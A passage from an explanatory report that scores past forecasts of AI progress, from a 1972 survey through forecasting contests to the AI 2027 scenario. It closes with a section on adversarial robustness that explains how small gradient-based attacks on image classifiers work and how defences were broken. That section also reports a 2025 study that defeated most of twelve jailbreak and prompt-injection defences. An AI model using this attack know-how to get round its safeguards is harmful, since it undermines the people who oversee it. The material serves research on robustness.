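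The record also has a large gap between 1971 and 1992, a period for which the search found only three individual predictions of human-level AI, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extended trends in computing power until machines matched an estimate of the brain's. According to Muehlhauser, most AI researchers in those years had realised how hard the goal was and had become wary of bold forecasts. Researchers who thought human-level AI was a century away had little reason to publish a date, so collections of published dates tend to leave them out.

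### The 1972 survey

Surveys also reach people who would never have volunteered a forecast. Donald Michie, who had taken on half of McCarthy's side of the Levy bet, ran the earliest known survey on human-level AI. In 1972 he asked British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Muehlhauser reports 67 respondents, and AI Impacts reports 63.

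| Answer | Share of respondents | Error factor by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | at least 2.7 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | at least 1.1 for an answer of 50 years |
| More than 50 years | 42% | none yet, because the answer has no end date |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The survey apparently offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected 35 years could not give that answer. AI Impacts takes the median answer to be 50 years, which meant 2022.

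That date has passed, so the median answer was too optimistic, but by much less than the well-known forecasts of the time. Its error factor is about 1.1 so far, while the factor for Good's 1970 forecast is already about 2.3. If someone builds a human-level AI by 2030, the median answer's factor will end up below 1.2, which would be excellent for a forecast over half a century. Respondents did not say how confident they were, so nobody can tell whether the 42% thought the goal would take 60 years or 600.

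Michie's survey is the best evidence that the famous early forecasts were not typical of the field. But it came near the end of the most optimistic period, and some of its respondents had already seen machine translation fall short of expectations. Researchers might have predicted shorter timelines in 1960, but nobody surveyed them then.

### How selection distorts the record

AI Impacts roughly estimated how volunteered forecasts differ from survey answers by comparing the median dates in several surveys with those in public statements by similar kinds of people. About half of the surveys gave later dates than the statements, and the rest gave similar dates. Overall, the survey dates were roughly a decade later. For example, attendees surveyed at a 2009 AGI conference gave a median of 2040, compared with 2033 in AGI researchers' public statements. The groups were small and loosely matched,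 but the result is what one would expect if people are more likely to publish surprising views.

The distortion continues after a forecast is published. Writers keep repeating spectacular failures and successes, while a forecast that was off by 10% makes a dull story. Cook's bet that a program would beat John Tromp at Go by the end of 2010 was close to correct, and few people outside computer Go have heard of it. This selection makes forecasters as a whole look more erratic than they are, though it does not necessarily favour late goals over early ones.

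Unresolved forecasts, by contrast, do bias a recent tally towards goals reached earlier than predicted, and this is the larger bias in long-range forecasts from the past ten years. For the first decades of AI, the largest bias probably comes from the selective publication of bold claims, which exaggerates how far goals lagged behind predictions. Someone who compares early optimists with recent pessimists may therefore see a change in forecasters' judgement that comes partly from how the two samples were formed.

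Surveys of AI researchers are still subject to some selection bias, because people who expect AI research to fail rarely make a career of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field.

### Scoring 32 forecasts from 2016

Forecasts of human-level AI are hard to score because so few have resolved. The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers also asked about shorter-term goals. For each of 32 tasks, researchers estimated the number of years until there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the task was feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

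Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, scored the median answers in February 2023 by checking whether an AI system had publicly achieved each task. The definition gave laboratories a year to do the work, so he compared the results with researchers' predictions for five and a half years after the survey.

He added up the probabilities for all 32 tasks and estimated that the researchers had expected about 9 to be feasible by then. He judged that 10 had been met. Some of the verdicts were subjective, and his 90% confidence interval ran from 7 to 15, but the total does not suggest that the researchers generally underestimated or overestimated difficulty.

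To measure accuracy task by task, Levermore used the *Brier score*. It takes the difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, then squares the difference and averages the results:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A forecaster who gives a task a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random scores about 0.33 on average.

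The researchers scored 0.21. Levermore then calculated what they would have scored if they had predicted earlier or later dates for every task.

| Change to every date | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| No change | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 (0.26 in his summary) |

Lengthening every estimate by half in response to the failures of the 1960s would have made these forecasts worse, and so would shortening every estimate in response to AlphaGo's win.

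The differences in the table are partly due to rounding. If researchers gave a task a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after ten, Levermore counted the chance at five and a half years as 10%. Drawing a straight line between the two estimates gives about 24%. Using this method for every task, the original dates still score best, but only slightly, at about 0.22, compared with about 0.25 for dates 1.5 times sooner and 0.23 for dates 1.5 times later.

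The score is also weak evidence of whether the researchers knew which tasks would come first. A forecaster who expected nine successes but didn't know which tasks they would be could have given every task a 28% chance and scored 0.22, almost the same as the experts. Levermore saw slight evidence that the researchers could tell which areas would move fastest, because the score worsened to 0.31 when he reassigned the dates among the tasks at random. But he reported only one random assignment, and shuffling confident forecasts onto the wrong tasks produces worse scores than giving every task the same modest chance.

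### Early on text, late on games and robots

The total was nearly right because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in game playing and robotics.

The median researcher had given eight of the tasks at least an even chance of being met by the scoring date. Four had been met: grouping images of unfamiliar objects, sorting very large lists, answering factual questions better than experts, and winning at poker. The four unmet tasks, all in games or robotics, were StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games from twenty minutes of play, and folding laundry.

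Researchers had given each of the remaining six successes less than an even chance. The six included writing good Python code, transcribing speech as well as a human and answering open-ended questions well. Researchers had expected each of these three to reach even odds only after ten years.

Some of the game goals may have been late because nobody with enough money tried to reach them. The survey asked what a leading laboratory could do within a year, but Levermore could only observe what laboratories had done and announced. A company has little commercial reason to become the world's best at Angry Birds. DeepMind's AlphaStar came close on StarCraft, outranking more than 99% of human players in 2019, but the survey's goal was a win at the highest level. A lack of commercial incentive is a less plausible explanation for the delay in folding laundry, because a robot that could do it would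 be worth a lot of money.

By the middle of 2026, 28 of the 32 tasks had passed their even-odds dates, compared with only eight at the 2023 count, so a new count would be a much better test. The researchers' answers imply that about 18 or 19 tasks should have been feasible by mid-2026. Levermore had judged all five of the tasks below unmet, but they may have been met since.

| Task | Even odds by | Error factor at the February 2023 verdict | Present status |
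|---|---|---|---|
| Win at Angry Birds | mid-2020 | at least 1.4 | unknown |
| Win at StarCraft | mid-2021 | at least 1.1 | unknown |
| Fold laundry as well as humans | end of 2021 | at least 1.0 | unknown |
| Beat a human in a 5 km race | mid-2026 | unresolved | unknown |
| Win the Putnam competition | 2051 | unresolved | unknown |

The factors in the table allow for the year that the survey gave laboratories to do the work. The Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students in North America, is the task most likely to have changed status, because AI has improved quickly at competition mathematics since 2023. If a system could win it by mid-2026, the forecast's error factor would be 0.3 or less, making it one of the survey's largest overestimates of difficulty.

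Levermore cautioned that accuracy in five-year forecasts may not carry over to forecasts of several decades. The tasks also had clearer descriptions than "human-level AI", and many extended work already under way in 2016, so they are a better guide to problems of that kind than to those that still need a new idea.

### How later surveys moved their dates

The 2016 survey also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a goal it called high-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts has since repeated the survey three times. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all of that year's questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022. Researchers answered the fourth survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article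 on a Hungarian news site, gives the results of all four surveys.

| Survey year | Year when the chance reaches 50% | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Between 2016 and 2024, the wait researchers predicted for human-level AI shrank by 27 years. Eight of those years had passed, and the other 19 came from researchers moving their predicted date earlier. More than half of that revision took place between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. These surveys don't fit the claim that human-level AI is always twenty years away.

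The revisions show that progress surprised many researchers, but they do not show that the 2016 forecast was wrong. If the goal is reached in 2042, that forecast will have an error factor of about 0.6. If researchers overreacted to language models and the goal is not reached until 2070, the 2016 forecast will have been slightly too optimistic. All four forecasts are unresolved, and using the latest to grade the first assumes that the latest is right.

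The wording of the question affects the forecast dates more than eight years of progress did. When the fourth survey asked when all occupations could be automated, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than for high-level machine intelligence. The two goals should be reached at about the same time, since a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every job. According to the survey paper, the reason for the large gap is unknown. The date for automating all occupations has also moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024, so the direction of the change is more reliable than any of the dates.

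As with the Go question, the answers also depend on whether researchers are asked for a date or a probability. In 2016, those asked when the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50% gave a median of 40 years, but those asked for the chance after 40 years gave a median of only 30%. The results also depend on the analysts' judgement. They have to fit a full curve of probabilities to each person's few answers and then combine the curves, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Levermore gives the 2016 survey's median date as 2056, five years earlier than the figure in the table.

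Some of the movement could also come from changes in who answered. For the fourth survey, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the sampled venues. Those researchers see new systems first, but their careers and shares also depend on fast progress, so it is unclear whether including more of them would make the forecast more accurate.

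The answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, and some forecasters have since moved their predicted dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) predicted that an AI able to replace a company's entire staff of human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They are a small team that already expected rapid progress, so their revision does not show how much the wider field's predictions have changed since December 2024.

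## Forecasting contests with scored questions

Forecasting contests avoid several problems with collected predictions. The organisers define the terms in advance, so nobody has to work out decades later what a forecaster meant. They also score every answer, so dull forecasts aren't left out. Most contests ask for probabilities, so someone who gave a surprising result a small chance scores better than someone who ruled it out.

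Contests can also avoid the bias from unresolved forecasts. Organisers usually ask what the best score will be on a fixed date, so they can grade every answer then, whether progress was fast or slow. A score above the forecast means that forecasters overestimated the difficulty.

The drawback is that the questions have to resolve soon and have clear answers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are a poor fit for questions about human extinction, because forecasters learn slowly whether they were right and good short-term stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Much the same is true of any research goal that takes decades. Most of the questions below ran for six months to four years, and many were about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Companies also compete for high scores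 on well-known benchmarks, so scores may rise faster than ability at similar work that nobody measures.

### Four benchmarks in 2021

Forecasters in a contest that began in August 2021 badly underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics (Steinhardt 2022, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*). Steinhardt and his colleagues commissioned the forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Between 60 and 70 people gave probabilities for the best score on each of four benchmarks, one of them in mathematics, as of June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

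- MATH contains problems from contests for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States. Computer science students scored between 40% and 90% on it, and the best AI model in 2021 scored 6.9%.
- MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on subjects from school level to professional exams. Guessing scores about 25%, and experts in each subject would score about 90%. The language model GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020.
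- Something Something v2 contains short videos of people handling everyday objects. The program has to name the action.
- Adversarial CIFAR-10 contains small pictures of ten kinds of object, such as ships and cats. An attacker makes tiny changes to each picture to fool the program, and the score is the share of pictures it still labels correctly.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference in points |
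|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the ranges that forecasters had thought 90% likely to contain them. If the ranges had been the right width and the four results independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%. But the MATH and MMLU results were not fully independent, since better language models raised both scores.

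CIFAR-10 was the only benchmark on which AI did worse than forecast, and the only one that measured a safety property, the ability to withstand an attack. The miss was small, and one result is not enough to show that safety research generally progresses more slowly than forecast.

### How much the MATH result depended on the date

The 50.3% score on MATH came from Minerva, a Google model announced on June 30, 2022, the day the question closed. The previous best was about 7%. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of far too low. When progress comes in jumps, judging a forecast by the result on a single day can be misleading.

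The forecasts for later years are a better test. Forecasters expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, which puts 50.3% at about the start of June 2025, nearly four years after they made the forecast. Minerva reached that score in ten and a half months, an error factor of about 0.2. By 2025 the best models scored about 97% on a set of 500 MATH problems.

The forecasters had some reason to be cautious. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, the researchers who built MATH had found that making models larger improved their scores very slowly. They wrote that substantial progress would need better algorithms if that trend continued. Minerva's developers changed the method by training a language model further on mathematical text, having it write out its reasoning, and taking the most common answer from many attempts. MATH's creators were therefore right that size alone would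 not be enough, but it took other researchers only about a year and a half to find a method that worked.

A jump of this size also had a precedent. On LAMBADA, an earlier test in which models predict the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's release. A low score on a new benchmark may mean that the tasks are hard, or only that few people have tried them.

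The forecasts may have been worse because the average payout was only about $20 per question and the website limited how wide a range people could enter. But the organisers had also paid about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Samotsvety faced no such limit, and it gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% even by 2026.

Steinhardt had thought the Hypermind forecasts for MATH were surprisingly high. He suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have predicted even less progress, but they had not recorded any predictions that could confirm this.

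### Better forecasts for 2023

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. The MMLU result, 86.4%, fell at his 66th percentile. Both results were close to the middle of his forecasts. The crowd forecast on Metaculus, another forecasting website, was slightly better.

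Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but missed again on MMLU. In the summer of 2022, their median forecast for the next year's MMLU score was about 72.5%, below the 74.2% that Steinhardt had estimated was already possible by combining two existing methods. Lack of practice may explain some of the surprise in 2022, but a year of feedback did not help everyone.

The improvement is also based on just two questions, and the answer to one depended on which systems the rules allowed. The model that scored 69.6% on MATH gained about ten points when a second model chose among its answers, but the organisers did not count the higher score because the developers had trained that system on data the rules excluded. If they had counted it, Steinhardt would probably have underestimated progress on both benchmarks. In August 2023 researchers reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could run computer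 code. The rules excluded that version too, because the students who had taken the test were not allowed calculators.

### Fast benchmarks and slow papers

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on Metaculus about AI progress, covering benchmarks, computing power, the number of papers in various fields, and economic measures such as the share prices of technology companies. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) used these to look for bias in the forecasts.

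For each question, Prieto found the percentile of the forecast at which the true value fell, reversing the scale for measures on which a lower number is better. An unbiased forecaster's results should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. If most are above 50, the forecaster expected too little progress.

He found no sign of bias across all the questions combined. When he separated them by type, he found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. They had also slightly overestimated the economic measures, but that difference could have been chance.

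An earlier analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, from July 2021 and cited by Prieto, found weak, inconclusive evidence of the opposite, that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Differences in the types of question may help explain why the two results disagree. In a set with many questions about papers and few about benchmarks, progress can be slower than forecast overall even if benchmark results come early. The 2021 analysis also came before the large jumps in language models' scores in 2022.

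Prieto doubted that some of the measures other than test scores showed much about AI, and so was wary of concluding that AI does well on tests while its effects on the world arrive slowly. The computing questions, for example, mostly concerned a list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, many of which run scientific simulations. The number of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines.

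The forecasts were also not very accurate. Metaculus's log score compares the probability a forecast gave to values near the true one with the probability an even forecast, which treats every value in the range as equally likely, would have given them. A score of 0 means the forecast did no better than the even one. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.70, and about 70% of them scored above 0. The average for all Metaculus questions with numerical answers was 2.17. Forecasts for about two years ahead were not clearly worse than those for less than one year ahead.

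### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The organisers recruited superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments, and experts on various threats to humanity. The 169 participants answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, then tried to persuade one another and could revise their forecasts.

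Of the 172 questions, 38 have now resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes. QuALITY tests whether a program can answer questions about long passages of text, and was not part of the 2021 contest. The Olympiad is the leading international mathematics contest for school students.

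| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Better language models helped with all four outcomes, so the outcomes were plainly not independent. The table therefore shows something closer to one large error about language models than four separate errors. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 by the experts'.

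The superforecasters' early forecasts were even lower. They gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, although Minerva reached 50.3% while the tournament was under way. Some of them may not have seen that result in time. In the later stage, one forecaster cited the 2021 contest as a warning not to underestimate progress. The group raised its MATH forecasts, but they were still too low.

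By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines captured about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. Superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes, and experts 600,000.

The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The experts on the two subjects were mostly different people, but the results suggest that the experts may have done better on AI because specialists tend to expect more progress in their own field, whether or not it happens. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

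Individual forecasters from either group also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, so these rules had an advantage. Predicting no change would have failed badly on MATH.

Accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-term risk. So far, these scores are of little help in deciding whose view of the next seventy years to trust.

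Both groups in the tournament thought the most expensive AI training run in 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million, while a writer at Planned Obsolescence expected the largest run to pass $1 billion by 2025. If the tournament estimates prove far too low, some of the error on benchmarks may have come from misjudging how much companies would spend, as may have happened with Go.

### AI Digest's 2025 survey

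By the end of 2024, forecasters had seen two years of rapid AI progress. That winter AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers to predict how AI would develop in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the 421 responses with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation.

The respondents were not a typical sample of researchers. Most had five years of AI experience or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters put the chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%.

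| Measure | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, tasks from hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer desktop | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
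| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code a model starts with, and a score of 1 matches a human expert's result. The forecast looks almost perfect, but the final score counted only five of the seven tasks, and nobody had tested some of the strongest models.

The close forecast on FrontierMath was partly luck. During the survey, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were too low, those made afterwards were slightly too high, and the combined median almost exactly matched the result.

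Forecasters underestimated the top Cybench score by twenty points. Some had expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because they might attract scrutiny. Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, perhaps because of faults in the benchmark. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it had audited 138 of the 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of those 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. These faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly might have scored only about 84%.

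About a third of respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained the result. Forecasters had become much better at judging their own uncertainty since 2021, or at least this group was better at it. But on revenue, only 58% of the ranges did.

The revenue forecast of $16 billion was about half the true figure. The survey's starting point of $4.7 billion relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was nearer $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling from the correct starting point would have given $19.2 billion, still far too low, because revenue grew about 4.8 times. With steady growth at that rate, revenue would have passed the forecast after about seven months, an error factor of 0.6.

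Revenue grew faster than even these unusually bullish forecasters expected. Because revenue is a real-world effect, this counts against the idea that only benchmark scores exceed forecasts. Public concern did fall short of the forecasts, but it depends on what people worry about as well as on what AI can do.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its published risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity and 65% for the ability to act without human control, and both ratings rose. The median was only 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but that rating rose too. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to someone with only basic training. OpenAI sets these ratings itself, so respondents had to predict the company's caution as well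 as its technology.

### Forecasts for 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, other experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 its organisers asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

The 2030 figure was soon out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%, so the 2026 question will resolve at 33% or higher.

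The set had only fifteen problems, though, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. A reader of the institute's post noted that the four best models before it had each solved one problem, and that together they had solved three different ones. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would get five or more right about 5% of the time, and a lucky score is more likely when people test many models and report the best. The panel probably expected too little progress, but the four-year gap exaggerates how far off it was.

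In April and May 2026, the organisers asked about the time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task it can complete 80% of the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

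Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's forecast and covered most of the increase that the other groups had expected by December. The forecasts are for the longest horizon at the end of the year, so their final error depends on later models.

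The experts' longer forecast fits poorly with their short one. The short forecast, growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December, implies doubling about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert gave 2030 and the superforecasters gave 2028. Some experts may have had good reasons to expect progress to slow, but a slowdown of that size needs an explanation.

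### A scenario that ran ahead of events

The AI Futures Project made the opposite error in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025. In the scenario, companies automate programming and then AI research, and by the end of 2027 they create machines far more capable than people. Unlike most such scenarios, it contains many numbers that readers can check.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates how fast each measure moved compared with the scenario and puts the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. If that pace continued, the scenario's error factor would be about 1.5.

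The scenario's accuracy varied widely across measures. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the score rose to 74.5%, which was about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, not in June as predicted.

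Grading choices also affect the total. Averaging the individual predictions would have given a mean of 75%, but seven of the fifteen were about computing power, so the authors averaged the categories instead. Progress on METR's time horizon was 66% of the pace in the curve the group originally published, which contained an error, and 104% of the pace in a corrected curve.

By August 2026 the group had raised its overall estimate to between 70% and 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It had also dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the increase may not mean that AI sped up. The scenario's largest error was overestimating how much the public would care about AI, and respondents to AI Digest's survey made the same error. The scenario also predicted that China's government would merge the country's leading AI projects by the middle of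 2026, which had not happened as far as the group knew.

The scenario was faster than some of its writers expected. Eli Lifland, for example, had put even odds on a superhuman programmer by 2030, while the scenario has one in 2027. If progress is slower than in the scenario, his forecast could still be right or even too cautious. The group also graded its own work, but it published its method, so others can check the grading.

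Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared how a wider set of forecasters did over the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen months. He also underestimated progress himself in a March 2025 article.

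Most of these results depend on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam doubts that benchmarks are a good guide to ordinary work. A benchmark needs tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, so it leaves out much of the messier work that people do. Naam argues that records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI show it completing much shorter tasks than METR's chart suggests. He also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the original *AI 2027* scenario implied.

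If Naam is right, a forecaster could underestimate the next benchmark score and still expect AI to do the work the benchmark is meant to represent sooner than it will. His evidence comes from only two companies, and he says Anthropic has not released comparable data. The self-driving forecasts failed in a similar way, because good demonstrations showed little about how the cars would handle rare situations.

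The table lists the errors by what people were forecasting. "Too little" means that they expected less progress, or a smaller increase, than occurred.

| Contest, panel or scenario | Forecasters | Quantity | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind contest, for June 2022 | 60 to 70 paid forecasters | MATH and MMLU scores | Far too little |
| Same | Same | Video recognition | Slightly too little |
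| Same | Same | Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Slightly too much |
| Forecasts for June 2023 | Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd | MATH and MMLU scores | About right |
| Same | Hypermind forecasters | MMLU score | Too little |
| Metaculus tournament, from 2019 | Metaculus crowd | Benchmarks | Too little |
| Same | Same | Computing power and number of papers | Too much |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters and experts | Three benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad | Too little, especially among superforecasters |
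| Same | Same | Hydrogen costs and carbon capture | Too much, especially among experts |
| AI Digest survey, for 2025 | 421 respondents | Five AI benchmarks | Mixed: two about right, two too little, one too much |
| Same | Same | AI companies' revenue | Too little, by about half |
| Same | Same | Public concern | Too much |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, late 2025 | Experts | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Too little, on a fifteen-problem test |
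| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, spring 2026 | Experts and superforecasters | 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Unresolved, but most of the expected rise came by May |
| *AI 2027* | Its authors | Benchmarks, revenue, computing power and other measures | Too much overall |

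## Estimates of how hard AI safety problems would be

Safety researchers have worked on some problems for more than ten years, long enough to compare early hopes with results. They have seldom said in advance when a problem would be solved or how anyone would know it was. The cases below are therefore harder to score than chess or Go, but they concern safety problems themselves.

### Adversarial robustness

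An AI system is *adversarially robust* if it behaves correctly even on inputs chosen to make it fail. In December 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that image-recognition networks badly lacked this property. When the researchers altered a photograph of a school bus too slightly for a person to notice, a network labelled it an ostrich.

An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate whether slightly raising or lowering each number in the image would push the answer towards the wrong label, then shift every number slightly in that direction. Each picture in CIFAR-10, the set of small images used in the 2021 forecasting contest, consists of 3,072 numbers. If shifting each number raises the score of the wrong label by 0.002, shifting them all raises it by about 6, which could easily change the answer.

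The early papers gave no date for a solution, so the researchers' expectations have to be inferred from their results, which were encouraging. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues took a network that reads handwritten digits and trained it on images altered to fool it, which cut its error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%. In 2015 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues reported that a method called defensive distillation had cut attackers' success rate in one test from 95% to less than 0.5%. Someone reading these papers could reasonably have expected a solution within a few years. But in 2016 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published an attack that beat defensive distillation every time.

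Other defences failed in much the same way. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted, and broke six completely and one partly. Two years later Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more, although their inventors had tried to test them against attacks designed specifically to break them.

Many of the broken defences had hidden the weakness without removing it. For example, a defence might round off the numbers in an image before the network processes them. A tiny shift in one number then usually changes nothing, so the attacker's calculation finds no change that would fool the network, and the attack fails. But the attacker can replace the rounding step with a smooth approximation, redo the calculation, and use the resulting image against the real network. Researchers mostly test their own defences against existing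 attacks, but an attacker can read the paper before designing a new one, so a published success rate is closer to a best case than to an average.

The main approach that has held up is adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly search for the most damaging small changes to the inputs and train the network on the altered inputs. In 2017 Aleksander Mądry and colleagues used it to reach about 45% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Forecasters expected the best accuracy to be 70.4% in June 2022. It was 66.6% then, and passed their forecast in February 2023, at 70.7%. That is an error factor of about 1.7, though the forecast looked only ten months ahead.

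In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy on attacked images, compared with nearly 100% on unaltered ones. They estimated that people would score about 90% on the attacked images, because some attacks change what the picture shows. They also calculated that closing the gap with larger networks and more data would take an impractical amount of computing. This toy version of the problem, with tiny pictures and a strict limit on what the attacker may change, was still unsolved after a decade.

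Attackers of language models have more freedom. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. A *prompt injection* is an instruction hidden in a web page or document that a model reads while working for someone else. In October 2025, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked twelve recent defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections. Attackers' success rates had originally been reported as near zero for most of these defences, but the team succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. In February 2025, Javier Rando and colleagues had argued that adversarial problems were less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate for language models than they had been for images. They warned that another decade of work might bring no meaningful progress.

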